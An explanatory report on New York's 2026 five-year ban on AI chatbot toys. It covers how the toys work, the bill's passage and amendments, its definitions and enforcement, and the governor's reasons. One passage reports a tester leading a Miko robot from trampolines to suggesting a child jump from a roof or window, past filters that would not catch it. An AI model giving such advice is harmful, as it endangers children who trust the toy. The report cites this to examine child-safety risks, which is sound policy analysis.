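# New York's AI toy ban: how the bill passed and why Governor Hochul signed it

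## What is an AI chatbot toy, and how does a bill become law in New York?

On 24 November 2026 Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, signed a five-year ban on making, distributing and selling children's toys with built-in AI chatbots. She signed it at Grandma's Place, a book and toy shop in Harlem (King, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, 2026). The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on the ninetieth day after it becomes law, 22 February 2027, and expires five years after that.

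Under the law, a "chatbot toy" is a children's toy with an AI companion, which is a system that simulates a continuing human-like relationship with its user. The ban applies to both online sellers and physical shops, and covers toys for children aged 12 and under, according to Hughes (2026) in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*.

### How a chatbot toy works

A chatbot toy may look like a teddy bear, a plastic rabbit, or a small robot with a screen for a face. City & State's *Gounardes wants moratorium on sale of AI chatbot-enabled kids’ toys* (2026) lists its parts as WiFi, a microphone and a large language model, the kind of AI that produces a chatbot's replies after training on very large amounts of text. The model normally runs on a company's servers, possibly on another continent, and the toy mainly relays the conversation.

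AI chatbot toys differ in when their microphones record. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes three arrangements among the toys its researchers bought. One toy records while the child holds down a button. Another starts recording when it hears a wake word, as Amazon's Alexa does, and continues for ten seconds after the speech stops. A third records whenever it is switched on, which the researchers discovered when it joined a conversation they were having nearby.

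The toy then sends the recording over the family's internet connection to a server, where software turns the speech into text. Some newer models process sound directly, without a transcript, but the rest of the sequence is much the same. The company that makes the transcript may not be the one that made the toy. The first printed version of the bill, which the New York State Senate published in March 2026, proposed a state study to examine, among other questions, whether outside firms process children's recordings for transcription, analytics, advertising or the training of AI models.

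Next the text goes to the large language model, usually with the toy maker's standing instructions (such as to play a cheerful bear, keep replies short, and remember that the listener is a young child) and the earlier part of the conversation, so that the reply fits what came before. The model builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time, using patterns from its training text. Nobody wrote the answer in advance, and the same question may well produce a different one tomorrow.

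Companies that make AI chatbot toys rarely own the models inside them. R.J. Cross, who leads U.S. PIRG's research on these toys, told Giella (2026), in *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*, that toy makers pay for access to general-purpose models designed for adults and put them inside products for children. OpenAI does not offer its ChatGPT chatbot to children under 13, yet FoloToy sells plush toys with ChatGPT inside that are marketed for children as young as three. As of March 2026, City & State noted, the major AI companies had not released toys of their own, but outside developers could build toys on their models. OpenAI announced a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, in 2025.

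Guardrails are the filters and instructions meant to keep a toy's replies suitable for children. A maker can use one filter to check the child's words before they reach the model, standing instructions to rule out subjects, and a second filter to check the reply before the toy plays it. Instructions make some replies much less likely but not impossible, and a filter is usually a program that estimates whether a passage is unsuitable, so it will sometimes be wrong. Murray and colleagues found that guardrails varied a good deal from one toy to the next.

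Finally, another program converts the text into synthetic speech, which the toy's speaker plays. When all goes well, this takes a few seconds, and the child can then reply.

An older talking doll plays one of a fixed set of recorded lines when a child pulls a string or presses a button, whatever the child has just told it. Someone at the company has heard every line the doll can say, but the maker of a chatbot toy can only test a sample of conversations and hope that the rest go the same way.

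A company can also change a chatbot toy remotely after selling it, by altering the guardrails or swapping the model on the server, whereas the doll stays the same. FoloToy, for example, took its Kumma bear off the market for a time in 2025 because of the bear's conversations, then repaired the guardrails. Giella cites U.S. PIRG's finding that it is now harder to tell which model generates the bear's replies.

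In November 2026, an AI chatbot toy called the Miko 3, a robot with a face on a screen, sold for $300, and the Ily Yeti, a plush creature with screens for eyes, sold for $199. A stuffed panda from GoLabs cost $120 and the Kumma bear $99, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Some makers also charge for the chatbot, which costs $4.99 a month in the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. Curio sells a plush rocket called Grok and a banana slug called Professor Linus.

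Lesser-known sellers offer many more. A coalition of child safety groups found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Many listings advertised a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. That count is already out of date, because by 3 December Amazon was removing many of the toys and tightening its checks on new ones, as Ulanoff reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (2026).

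### From bill to floor vote

New York's legislature has two houses, a Senate of 63 members and an Assembly of 150. According to the New York State Assembly's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (2018), members introduce about 14,000 bills a year, the legislature acts on about 2,000 of them, and the governor signs about 800.

Both houses have to pass a bill, and going through one house after the other is slow, so a senator and an Assembly member often introduce matching bills at about the same time. These are companion bills, known in Albany as "same-as" bills, as Big I NY's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (2025), a guide for insurance agents, explains. The toy ban's companion bills were S.9408, from Senator Andrew Gounardes of southern Brooklyn, and A.11144, from Assembly member Rebecca Kassay of Port Jefferson on Long Island. A bill that has not become law by the end of the two-year legislative term,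 currently 2025 and 2026, has to start again under a new number.

Each bill goes first to a committee, in this case Consumer Protection in the Senate and Science and Technology in the Assembly. The committee can send the bill on, amend it or reject it. It can also stop the bill by holding it for further study.

When a house amends a bill, the bill keeps its number and the new version gets a print letter: A for the first amendment, B for the second, and so on. Each house letters only its own amendments, so the letters on two companion bills may differ. The toy ban ended up as S.9408A and A.11144B because the Senate amended its bill once and the Assembly amended its bill twice.

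A bill that clears committee goes on the calendar, the list of measures waiting for a vote. Members must have the bill on their desks for three days before they vote, unless the governor sends a "message of necessity" and the house accepts it, according to a New York State Senate guide. The Senate majority leader and the Assembly speaker decide which bills on the calendar come to the floor, so even a widely supported bill can reach the end of the session without a vote. To pass, a bill needs a majority of each house, which is 32 senators and 76 Assembly members.

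Companion bills are separate bills, and the governor can sign only one of them, so once the first house passes its version, the second house sets its own aside and votes on the first house's bill. The New York City Bar Association's glossary, *New York State Legislative Process*, lists this as substitution, and the two texts must be identical. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A11144B* (2026) gives that bill's status as "Via S9408 - Passed Assembly", which means the Assembly passed the ban by voting for the Senate's bill.

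### From floor vote to signature

Officially, the legislature then presents the bill to the governor, but in practice it waits for the governor to request it, which can take months. *The Bill Passed*, an explainer from the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, attributes the delay to the number of bills. The legislature passed 1,007 bills in 2022 and 839 in 2023, and the session ends in early June, so the governor's staff spend the rest of the year reviewing them. They request bills in small batches, usually starting with the simple ones and leaving the contentious ones for last, some as late as New Year's Eve. In the meantime, they consult supporters and opponents.

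When a bill passes the Senate first, the Senate should send it to the governor within 45 days of its return from the Assembly. But the sponsor can ask the Senate to hold the bill, and sponsors typically do so until the governor is ready. A bill that passes in the first week of June can therefore wait until late autumn without anything having gone wrong. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* made this point about the AI bills of 2026, and suggested that Hochul might leave controversial ones until after the November election.

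Once the bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law. The New York State Assembly calls this "pocket approval" in its guide for citizens. Reinvent Albany could find no recent case of this happening.

Most official guides add a second rule: when the legislature is out of session, the governor has 30 days to act, and the bill dies if the governor does nothing. In practice, this rule does not cover every bill delivered after June, because the legislature has not formally adjourned since the 1970s. Reinvent Albany concluded from past records that the ten-day rule applies to bills delivered up to 21 December, and the 30-day rule only to those delivered in the last ten days of the year. The group is not sure the 30-day rule is constitutional and has invited corrections. A bill that reaches the governor in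 November is subject to the ten-day limit.

If the governor vetoes a bill, the legislature can still enact it with two-thirds of each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members.

The governor can also sign a bill in exchange for the legislature's agreement to change it later, as Hochul often does. Each signed bill receives a chapter number in that year's laws, so the later bill that changes it is called a chapter amendment. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* gives an invented example. The legislature votes to cut the limit on campaign donations from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor opposes the cut but does not want to be seen vetoing it, so she agrees to sign if the legislature will pass a second bill setting the limit at $12,000. The limit is $2,000 from the day the first law takes effect until she signs the second.

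Chapter amendments range from correcting a reference to the wrong section of law to removing most of what the original bill was meant to do. The governor, the leaders of the two houses and the bill's sponsors negotiate them in private, and the legislature usually passes them between January and March. These deals are informal and nonbinding, but Reinvent Albany knows of no case in which one fell through.

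Gounardes has been through this process before with the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. He sponsored it with Assembly Member Alex Bores. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, more than six months after the usual end of the session, and agreed on a revised bill with the legislature the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). City & State described the result as watered down.

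### Timeline, March 2026 to February 2027

- 8 March 2026: Gounardes tells a panel on AI that he is drafting a moratorium, a ban with an end date, on AI toys.
- 10 March: Gounardes introduces S.9408 in the Senate.
- 24 April: Kassay introduces A.11144 in the Assembly.
- 2 June: Gounardes welcomes the bill's passage by the Senate, in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026).
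- First week of June: the legislative session ends, with the bill through both houses.
- 28 October: Hochul signs a separate law against "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk with under-18s, as Levy reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).
- 23 November: more than 155 child safety groups and experts ask Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys.
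- 24 November: Hochul signs the toy ban.
- 3 December: news breaks that Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store.
- 1 January 2027: the October law on companion chatbots takes effect.
- 22 February 2027: the toy ban takes effect.

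## Who proposed the ban, and how did it pass the legislature?

Senator Andrew Gounardes announced the ban on Sunday 8 March 2026, before he had finished writing it. He was speaking about AI at an event held by the Met Council, a New York nonprofit, alongside Assembly Member Alex Bores, his partner on the RAISE Act. Gounardes said that he had three little kids and that there was "no way in hell" a teddy bear or a Barbie should have a chatbot in it. He promised a moratorium on such toys "once they come to market", although companies were already selling them.

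Gounardes's spokesperson told City & State that the bill's details were not yet final and declined to share a draft. Gounardes did not yet know who would sponsor it in the Assembly. Hochul's office promised only to review any bill that passed both houses. The industry group Tech:NYC wanted the state to pass a general data privacy law first.

Bores would have been an obvious partner because he is a computer scientist and was running for Congress in Manhattan on a platform of AI regulation, while an industry-backed political committee spent heavily against him. (Neither he nor Gounardes is hostile to AI in general, and both told the audience that they use it every day.) But Bores spent the session on other AI bills, and Rebecca Kassay, a Democrat, took on the toy ban. Kassay has argued for it mainly as consumer protection. At the signing, Hughes reported, she called for consumer protections,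 especially those for young people, to keep up with technology.

Kassay introduced the Assembly bill alone. By the first amended version, in May, three more Assembly Democrats had joined her: Phil Steck from the Albany area, Deborah Glick of Manhattan and Andrew Hevesi of Queens. The printed Senate bill lists only Gounardes.

### The sponsors' case for a ban

Gounardes made his fullest case for the bill in a release that the New York State Senate published on 2 June, after it had passed the bill. He opened with Talky Tina, the doll in a 1963 episode of *The Twilight Zone*. He said she takes advantage of a lonely child, though in the episode she mostly threatens the girl's stepfather. He then accused "Big Tech" of putting profits before children's safety. That label fits the companies that supply the language models better than toymakers such as FoloToy and Curio, which are small by comparison.

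The background notes from his office are more specific and begin with emotional attachment. A chatbot toy is always available and adapts its replies to the child, and the office cited a study as showing that companies design the toys this way to make children attached to them. The office worried most about children under five, who in its view cannot yet tell an AI from a human. It did not name the study in the notes, so readers cannot check how the researchers determined what the designers intended. Attachment is also not harmful in itself, since children have always grown attached to toys, including ones that cannot talk. This argument therefore depends on how a toy that talks back affects children over time.

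The office answered that the toy takes the place of people. A child who spends hours with a chatbot may get less practice at empathy, communication and adapting to others, and the office thought the danger was greatest for children who are already isolated or who have depression, anxiety or autism. It cited survey results in which nearly two-thirds of parents were concerned that AI toys would reduce time with friends and family, and 63% expected less time for other kinds of play, such as crafts, blocks and going outdoors. These results reflect parents' concerns and expectations and do not measure what has happened to any child.

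The release cites a conversation in which a tester told a Miko robot that they loved to jump, and it asked whether they liked trampolines. When the tester mentioned high places, Miko recommended diving boards. The tester then mentioned jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else they could jump from. Miko suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and reminded the tester to be safe.

Miko gave a friendly answer to each line, so the conversation got from trampolines to the roof without the tester using a rude or obviously dangerous word. A filter for sex, swearing or weapons would probably have blocked nothing. Gounardes's office attributed the problem to the models' training on adult internet content and to the toys' failure to recognize from context when a child might be about to get hurt. The tester was leading the robot on, and one conversation cannot show how often this happens.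 But a five-year-old could easily ask the same question, and is much less likely than an adult to notice that the answer is terrible.

Of the harms in the release, the loss of privacy depends least on a theory of child development. The office argued that some toys record family discussions in the background as well as the child's conversation, and that at least some models share data with outside companies for analytics and advertising. It could point to a case from February 2026, when two US senators identified a public website where anyone could download thousands of pieces of data about Miko's interactions with specific children.

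The last complaint was about money. Some of the toys come with virtual currencies, paid content and subscriptions that limit how long a child can use them. The office acknowledged that many children's apps do the same, but it found the practice worse in a toy intended to make a child emotionally dependent, since the child may find it hard to stop at an arbitrary time limit. This argument depends on the one about attachment, because the subscriptions are little more than an annoyance for parents if children do not come to depend on the toys.

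The office also cited a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into seven major chatbot developers, and wrote that several of them had put AI companions into toys. The major AI companies had not released their own toys as of March, so the office may have meant toys that other companies had built on these developers' models.

Gounardes's office wrote that companies had "not yet" proved the toys safe, and that the state should hold the toys back while experts study their effects and work out protections. He did not claim to have proved that the toys harm children. When the five-year ban ends, lawmakers can extend it or allow the toys, with or without new rules. This argument for a temporary ban assumes that someone will do the research before it ends.

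### From introduction to passage

Gounardes introduced S.9408 on 10 March, two days after the Met Council event. Kassay introduced the companion bill in the Assembly, A.11144, on 24 April. The two bills started from the same draft and have the same drafting number at the foot of the page.

Kassay's bill then moved quickly, according to the list of actions in FastDemocracy's *Relates to a prohibition on chatbot toys* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site:

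- 8 May: the Assembly prints the first amended version, A.11144A.
- 13 May: the Science and Technology Committee approves the bill and sends it to Codes, the committee that reviews bills with penalties.
- 14 May: the Assembly prints the second amended version, A.11144B.
- 20 May: Codes approves the bill and sends it to Rules, the committee through which the Assembly's leaders manage the end of the session.
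- 28 May: Rules approves the bill and puts it on the calendar as number 243, ready for a vote.
- 2 June: the Assembly substitutes the Senate's bill, S.9408A, for Kassay's.

The bill's history in the Senate is less clear. Gounardes's amended bill, S.9408A, has the same text as Kassay's A.11144B. Bill drafters number successive drafts, and the number on the New York State Senate's copy of S.9408A comes immediately after the one on A.11144B. Gounardes therefore probably amended his bill in mid-May or later to match Kassay's. If so, the wording that became law first appeared in the Assembly, although the idea and the original draft came from the Senate.

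The Senate had passed S.9408A by 2 June, the date of both Gounardes's release and the substitution. The Assembly almost certainly passed the toy ban between 2 and 5 June, because the session ended that week. The last bill the Assembly passed on 5 June was a measure on bots that scrape news sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*. Later that month, City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* listed the toy ban among the bills that had passed both houses.

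The bill trackers and press coverage do not include the exact date of the Assembly vote, the vote counts in either house, or any account of a floor debate, so it is impossible to tell how many members opposed the ban or what they said. FastDemocracy has no voting record for the bill.

The law's chapter number and the date the legislature delivered the bill to Hochul are also missing. Under the ten-day limit, a bill she signed on 24 November cannot have reached her before 12 November, so the legislature delivered it more than five months after passing it, and after the election.

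The legislature approved the ban along with other AI bills at the end of a session delayed by late budget talks. Bores and Senator Kristen Gonzalez sponsored the bill on companion chatbots and minors that Hochul signed in October, and Bores and Gounardes sponsored one that would make AI developers disclose their training data. According to MultiState, lawmakers also voted to stop shops from using personal data to set individual prices and to make larger employers report each year on how AI affects hiring and jobs. Gonzalez's broader New York AI Act, which included ethical and transparency rules for AI companies, did not pass.

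The toy ban is much stricter than the October law because it prohibits the whole product. The October law, which covers chatbots in general, prohibits only particular features for users under 18, such as those that encourage emotional dependency.

By the time New York's bill passed, California's Senate had approved a similar one, a member of Congress had introduced a federal version, and a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys had died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

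### What changed between the versions

The bill became much shorter as it moved through the legislature. Every version kept the core of the bill, a five-year ban with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. Most of the rest changed in the first amended version, on 8 May.

| | First version (S.9408 and A.11144) | A.11144A, 8 May | A.11144B, 14 May, and S.9408A, the text signed |
|---|---|---|---|
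| State study | Four agencies must report within four years | None | None |
| Start of the ban | 60th day after becoming law | 90th day | 90th day |
| Whom the attorney general can sue | Any person or business that breaks the law | An operator | An operator |
| When the attorney general can sue | After a violation | After a violation, or when one is about to happen | After a violation, or when one is about to happen |
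| Definition of "child" | A person under 13 | None | None |
| Severability clause | Yes | Yes | No |

Hochul signed the bill on 24 November, so the ban would have started on 23 January 2027 under the original 60-day delay, a month earlier than under the final text.

The change in enforcement may matter more. In the first version, the attorney general could sue any person or business that broke the law. In the New York State Senate's copy of A.11144A and in later versions, the enforcement section mentions only an "operator", meaning whoever operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. This may exclude a shop that only sells the toy. But the same amendment also widened the attorney general's powers by allowing a case against an operator who is "about to" break the law. In every version, the attorney general can win without proving that a toy injured anyone.

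The law omits the first version's definition of "child." That version used the word almost entirely to describe what the agencies should study, so the definition was no longer needed once the study was removed. The law also omits the definitions of "AI model training" and "data analytics." It still has an age limit because it uses the federal definition of a children's toy.

The bill contained a severability clause until 14 May. Under such a clause, the rest of a law is meant to stay in force if a court strikes down one part. This one also stated that the legislature would have passed the law even without the invalid part. The New York State Senate's copy of A.11144B omits the clause. Its removal probably matters little, since New York courts can save the valid part of a law without such a clause, and a law with only three short sections has few parts to save.

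### What happened to the study

The study was the largest part of the original bill. The first version, on the New York State Senate's site, would have required the secretary of state, the commissioner of mental health, the attorney general and the head of the state's digital innovation office to report on the risks and benefits of chatbot toys for children. They would have posted the report online and sent it to the governor, the leaders of both houses and the chairs of four committees. It was due within four years after the ban began, which would have given lawmakers about a year with the report before the ban expired.

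The agencies would have had to cover fourteen subjects, plus anything else they thought relevant. Several concerned child development: whether the toys have educational value, whether children become dependent on them, whether they replace human company, and how the effects differ with age. On parental controls, the agencies were to ask how well they work and how many parents use them. The other subjects included inappropriate replies, responses to a child in danger, the collection and sale of data, security against breaches, and techniques for getting users to spend money.

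Nearly all the harms in Gounardes's June release are on this list. In March, his bill listed emotional dependency and lost human contact as possibilities for the agencies to investigate over four years, along with educational value. By June, his office was presenting the harms with more confidence, though nobody had carried out the study.

The first amended version removed the study on 8 May, and no later version restored it. But Gounardes's 2 June release described the ban as lasting "while an interagency task force" of the same four agencies studied the risks. The release cites the amended bills, S.9408A and A.11144B, neither of which contains a study or a task force.

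Two legislative trackers repeated the mistake. MultiState told its readers in June that the toys would be off the market while a task force studied their effect on development. The summary in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026) still describes a study due within four years and gives the old definition of a child as someone under 13.

Gounardes's staff probably wrote the background notes from the March version and did not update them, and MultiState may have relied on the notes or on the same early text. LegiPlex's summary matches the first version. It seems less likely that the office meant to mislead anyone, since the amended bill was public and short. Still, legislators and reporters who relied on the release would have thought the bill included both a ban and a study.

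Neither Gounardes nor Kassay appears to have given a public reason for the cut, so any explanation is a guess. Cost is one possibility, because a four-year study by four agencies takes staff and money, and the bill provided neither. The agencies or the legislature's leaders may have objected, or the sponsors may have wanted a bill with less to argue about so late in the session.

Gounardes still described the ban as a chance to learn. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026), a staff report on FingerLakes1.com, reports that he said at the signing that the pause would give New York time to study how the toys affect children and to develop safeguards. The law doesn't prevent such a study. An agency could start one, and universities and consumer groups can test the toys or follow children who use them in other states. But the law no longer requires anyone to do this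 research, and it sets no deadline for findings. When the ban expires on 22 February 2032, lawmakers will have to decide what comes next using whatever research others have done.

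## What does the law forbid, and whom can the state penalise?

S.9408A, the bill Hochul signed, is little more than a page long. One section defines the terms, one bans the toys, and one lets the attorney general go to court. The definitions are difficult because the drafters took the two most important ones from other laws.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026) defines a product as a chatbot toy "when an AI companion is embedded in or integrated with a children's toy". The ban therefore covers only children's toys that have an AI companion. The words "integrated with" are useful because the language model normally runs on a distant server. Without them, a toymaker could argue that its toy bear contained only a microphone, a speaker and a WiFi chip.

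### What is a children's toy?

The definition of a children's toy comes from a 2008 federal law against phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic (govinfo, *Prohibition on sale of certain products containing specified phthalates*). Federal regulators use the same definition, which covers consumer products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for a child aged 12 or younger, "for use by the child when the child plays" (CustomsMobile, *§ 1307.2 Definitions*).

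So the manufacturer's purpose matters more than who ends up with the product. A phone does not become a toy because a six-year-old plays with it, and a teddy bear is still a toy if an adult collector buys it. This could matter for the Amazon listings with conflicting ages. An age setting of 16 to 18 and an advertisement for three-year-olds are both some evidence of what the manufacturer intended, but a court would probably find the advertisement more convincing.

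### What is an AI companion?

The other definition comes from a New York law on AI companions that took effect in November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is an AI system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". The relationship can be romantic, but friendship or simple companionship also counts. The system has to simulate it by doing the following:

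- "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions and user preferences", in order to personalize the conversation and keep the user engaged;
- "asking unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct reply to the user;
- "sustaining an ongoing dialogue concerning matters personal to the user".

The word "and" joins the items, so on the ordinary reading a system needs all three. GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) also reads them together. Courts sometimes treat "and" as "or" when the literal meaning would defeat a law's purpose, and the attorney general could ask for that here. But the ban would still cover plenty under the literal meaning, and courts tend to be cautious about broadening a law that carries penalties.

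The word "designed" may cause more trouble. A general-purpose language model may ask a child "How did that make you feel?" without any instruction from the toymaker, and the company could then say it never designed the toy to do so. The attorney general would presumably point to the toy's standing instructions, its advertising and the company's own tests, because the company's defence would be weaker if it knew the toy asked such questions and sold it anyway.

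The definition excludes customer service systems, tools for a business's internal use, and systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A toymaker would find it hard to present a homework robot as a research tool if the packaging also advertised it as a friend.

The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, pointed out in its 2026 memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the AI companion law had been in effect for less than six months and that the attorney general had not yet had a chance to enforce it.

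### Did the October law change the definition?

No. The law on companion chatbots and minors that Hochul signed in October borrows the main part of the section 1700 definition, without the exclusions, and provides that it does not amend the article containing that section. The text is in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). (Both it and the toy ban create an "article 48" with sections numbered from 1800, so a reference to section 1801 could mean either law until the legislature renumbers one of them.)

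The October law also creates a wider category, the "covered AI companion", which includes almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language. A system does not have to remember the user or ask about feelings to qualify. The toy ban does not use this category, so a talking toy can fall outside the ban and still have to follow the October rules.

*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that those rules prohibit twelve kinds of feature. One is asking a minor unsolicited questions about emotions, which section 1700 describes in nearly the same words. Another is using personal information from an earlier session. Removing these features to comply with the October law may mean that a toy no longer counts as an AI companion, and so is no longer a chatbot toy. If that reading is right, the toymaker could keep selling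 the redesigned toy in New York during the ban, with the same language model inside.

### Four products under the definition

No court has applied the definition to a toy, so these are readings of the text, not rulings.

A doll that plays recorded lines is almost certainly legal, even if one line is "Are you sad today?", because it plays the same recording to every child and stores nothing about any of them. *New York’s chatbot-toy ban leaves holiday shoppers with a decision to make* (2026), a staff report on FingerLakes1.com, likewise tells parents that recorded phrases or a button do not automatically make a toy a chatbot toy.

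A plastic rabbit that uses a language model to answer questions about dinosaurs, and forgets everything when the child switches it off, is probably legal too, although Giella described the law as covering toys that let children talk to AI chatbots, as this one does. The rabbit builds no lasting relationship and does not ask about the child's feelings. The attorney general could point out that it remembers the earlier part of the same conversation, and that the definition refers to "prior interactions" as well as earlier sessions, but the rabbit would still lack the other two features. Telling a child where to find matches would not make it illegal under the toy ban, because the definition does not depend on whether a toy's replies are dangerous or sexual.

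The ban most clearly covers a robot that remembers a child's name and favorite games, asks unprompted whether the child is still upset about school, and continues that conversation the next day. The Miko 3 may be close to this. Giella reports that it recognizes faces and voices, personalizes its content, and is marketed as a "companion" that helps children express their feelings. It has a setting that turns the chatbot off, but this probably would not exempt it, since the chatbot is still part of the toy when the shop sells it.

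FoloToy's bears are harder to classify because the AI is in a removable box, and a bear without the box is an ordinary stuffed animal. If FoloToy sold the boxes separately, it could argue that a box is not a toy. The attorney general could reply that the box's only purpose is to go inside a toy.

The ban does not cover a general smart speaker, even one whose assistant remembers the family and asks everyone how they feel, because its manufacturer did not design it for children's play. The laws on AI companions could still apply to it. A children's edition shaped like an owl would be harder to classify, and the answer might depend on whether the company sold it for play or for music and bedtime stories.

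The toy ban has no exemption for toys that stay in character. A New York law on online platforms, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the section 1700 definition but exempts game characters that keep to the game's story and do not start conversations about the user's real life, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*. A toy dragon that talks only about its castle may fall outside the toy ban even without an exemption, since it never discusses anything personal to the child.

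Parents and shopkeepers mostly can't see these differences. As GeekRadar points out, a bear that plays a recorded fact and a bear that remembers the child could seem identical in a thirty-second demonstration. The law does not require a label, and unlike the October law it does not expressly assign the attorney general to write detailed rules. It has only a standard sentence allowing any rules needed to put it into effect, so courts may have to settle the doubtful cases.

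### What the ban covers

Nobody may "manufacture, exchange, hold for sale, distribute, or sell" a chatbot toy in New York. The ban applies to individuals and businesses and to their agents, employees, affiliates and owners.

"Hold for sale" covers stock in a warehouse or a back room, so a shop can break the law without selling anything. The law makes no exception for toys the shop bought before the ban started. Manufacturing is itself a violation, so a factory in Buffalo could not make chatbot toys even if it shipped them all to Ohio. "Exchange" and "distribute" cover more than ordinary sales, and might include a company giving the toys away as a promotion.

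The law does not forbid buying, owning or using a chatbot toy, so families can keep toys such as the Miko, and children can take them to a friend's house. But the ban has no exception for used toys or private sellers, so a parent who sold a used robot at a yard sale would technically violate it. The attorney general probably could not fine that parent, for reasons that also affect shops.

Running the chatbot is not on the list either. A company can apparently keep its servers on for toys it sold before the ban, as long as it follows the October law and the other rules on AI companions. This spares families from having an expensive toy suddenly stop talking, but the ban does little for children who already have one.

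It is somewhat unclear whether the words "in this state" cover sales by a website elsewhere that ships to a New York address. A sale delivered to Brooklyn is probably a sale in New York. The October law is clearer because it expressly covers people outside the state and conduct that happens only partly in New York.

### How the attorney general can enforce it

The attorney general can ask a court to order an operator to stop violating the law and seek a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The attorney general does not have to prove an injury, so the state avoids the difficult task of showing that a particular conversation harmed a child.

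A court can also grant preliminary relief, meaning a temporary order to stop selling while the case continues. That could matter more to a toymaker than the eventual penalty, because a case might easily last a year and a company that misses one Christmas season may go out of business.

A company that runs the chatbot in its own teddy bear and keeps selling the bear in New York for the first 30 days of the ban could face a penalty of up to $450,000 (30 × $15,000) if the court treats the sales as one continuing violation. To take in that much, the company would have to sell about 4,500 bears at $99 each, the price of a Kumma bear.

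But the law does not define "each violation". If the company also had 100 bears in a New York warehouse throughout those 30 days, and the court counted each bear separately, the maximum for the stock alone would be 100 × 30 × $15,000, or $45 million. It's hard to imagine a court imposing that on a small toymaker, but the maximum depends heavily on how the court counts violations.

The law imposes civil penalties and carries no prison terms. It gives parents no right to sue under it and does not mention refunds. The October law allows up to $25,000 per violation, without the daily multiplier, and lets the attorney general seek refunds, damages and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

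### Can the state fine a shop?

Nobody may sell a chatbot toy, so the ban applies to both physical and online shops, as Hughes reported. But the attorney general can act only against an "operator", someone who "operates or provides an AI companion in a children's toy". A business therefore owes a penalty only if it is an operator and does something the law forbids.

A toymaker that runs its own chatbot and sells the toy meets both conditions. A company that only supplies the language model may count as an operator, but it does not make or sell toys. A shop sells toys, but it is an operator only if selling a bear with a chatbot inside counts as "providing" the chatbot.

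In ordinary English it might. The 2025 law on AI companions defines operator similarly, and lawyers have read that definition broadly. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that it includes providers as well as operators, and the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* says the law covers any person or entity that operates or provides an AI companion in New York. The attorney general could add that a ban on selling would achieve little if the state cannot penalize most of the sellers.

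The rest of the text favors the shops. The toy ban's definition of "user" lists operators, manufacturers, sellers, resellers and distributors separately, which suggests that a seller is not automatically an operator. However, the list also includes a "commercial provider", so its categories may overlap. Lawmakers also chose "operator" over the first version's wider wording, but allowed cases against "any person" in the October law. Hochul signed both laws within a month, and a court would probably assume the different words have different meanings.

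An independent toy shop that only stocks the toys probably does not face the $15,000 penalty. A retailer that sells a chatbot toy under its own brand and arranges the AI service is at much greater risk. So is a shop with the same owner as the toymaker, because the definition of operator includes affiliates and subsidiaries. No court or law firm appears to have addressed the question publicly as of early December 2026.

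A shop that is not an operator would not owe the daily penalty, but it could still be sued if it kept selling chatbot toys. New York's Executive Law separately allows the attorney general to sue businesses that repeatedly act illegally, and to ask a court for restitution, damages and an order to stop.

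## What reasons did Hochul give for signing?

Hochul gave four reasons for signing the ban: the toys can talk to children about harmful subjects, they can manipulate children's feelings, they can invade children's privacy, and nobody regulates the AI inside them. She said much more about these dangers than about why the state should ban the toys instead of setting safety rules for them.

### What she said on 24 November

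Hochul held a news conference on the Tuesday before Thanksgiving at Grandma's Place, a Harlem toy shop. TechRadar's *‘There are toys out there that could be harmful to your children’* reports that she presented the signing partly as a warning to parents, and suggested play that "stretches their imagination" instead. She said some toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and using explicit talk that no parent would want a child to hear. Hughes quotes her as adding that children were hearing this "from a toy that you trust with your child".

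Trust matters because parents supervise toys less than they supervise phones. Most parents know a phone can show a child almost anything, and many set limits on it. Few would hesitate to leave a four-year-old alone with a teddy bear, so a chatbot inside the bear may do much of its talking when no adult is listening.

Hochul's written statement was more general. As Giella quotes it, she said parents should not have to worry about "dangerous chatbots disguised as toys" that could expose children to inappropriate conversations, manipulate their feelings or put their privacy at risk. She called the issue "deeply personal" to her as New York's "first mom governor", and said it was her job to put families first when unregulated AI poses a threat. TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a slightly different version, with the phrase "mom and grandma governor".

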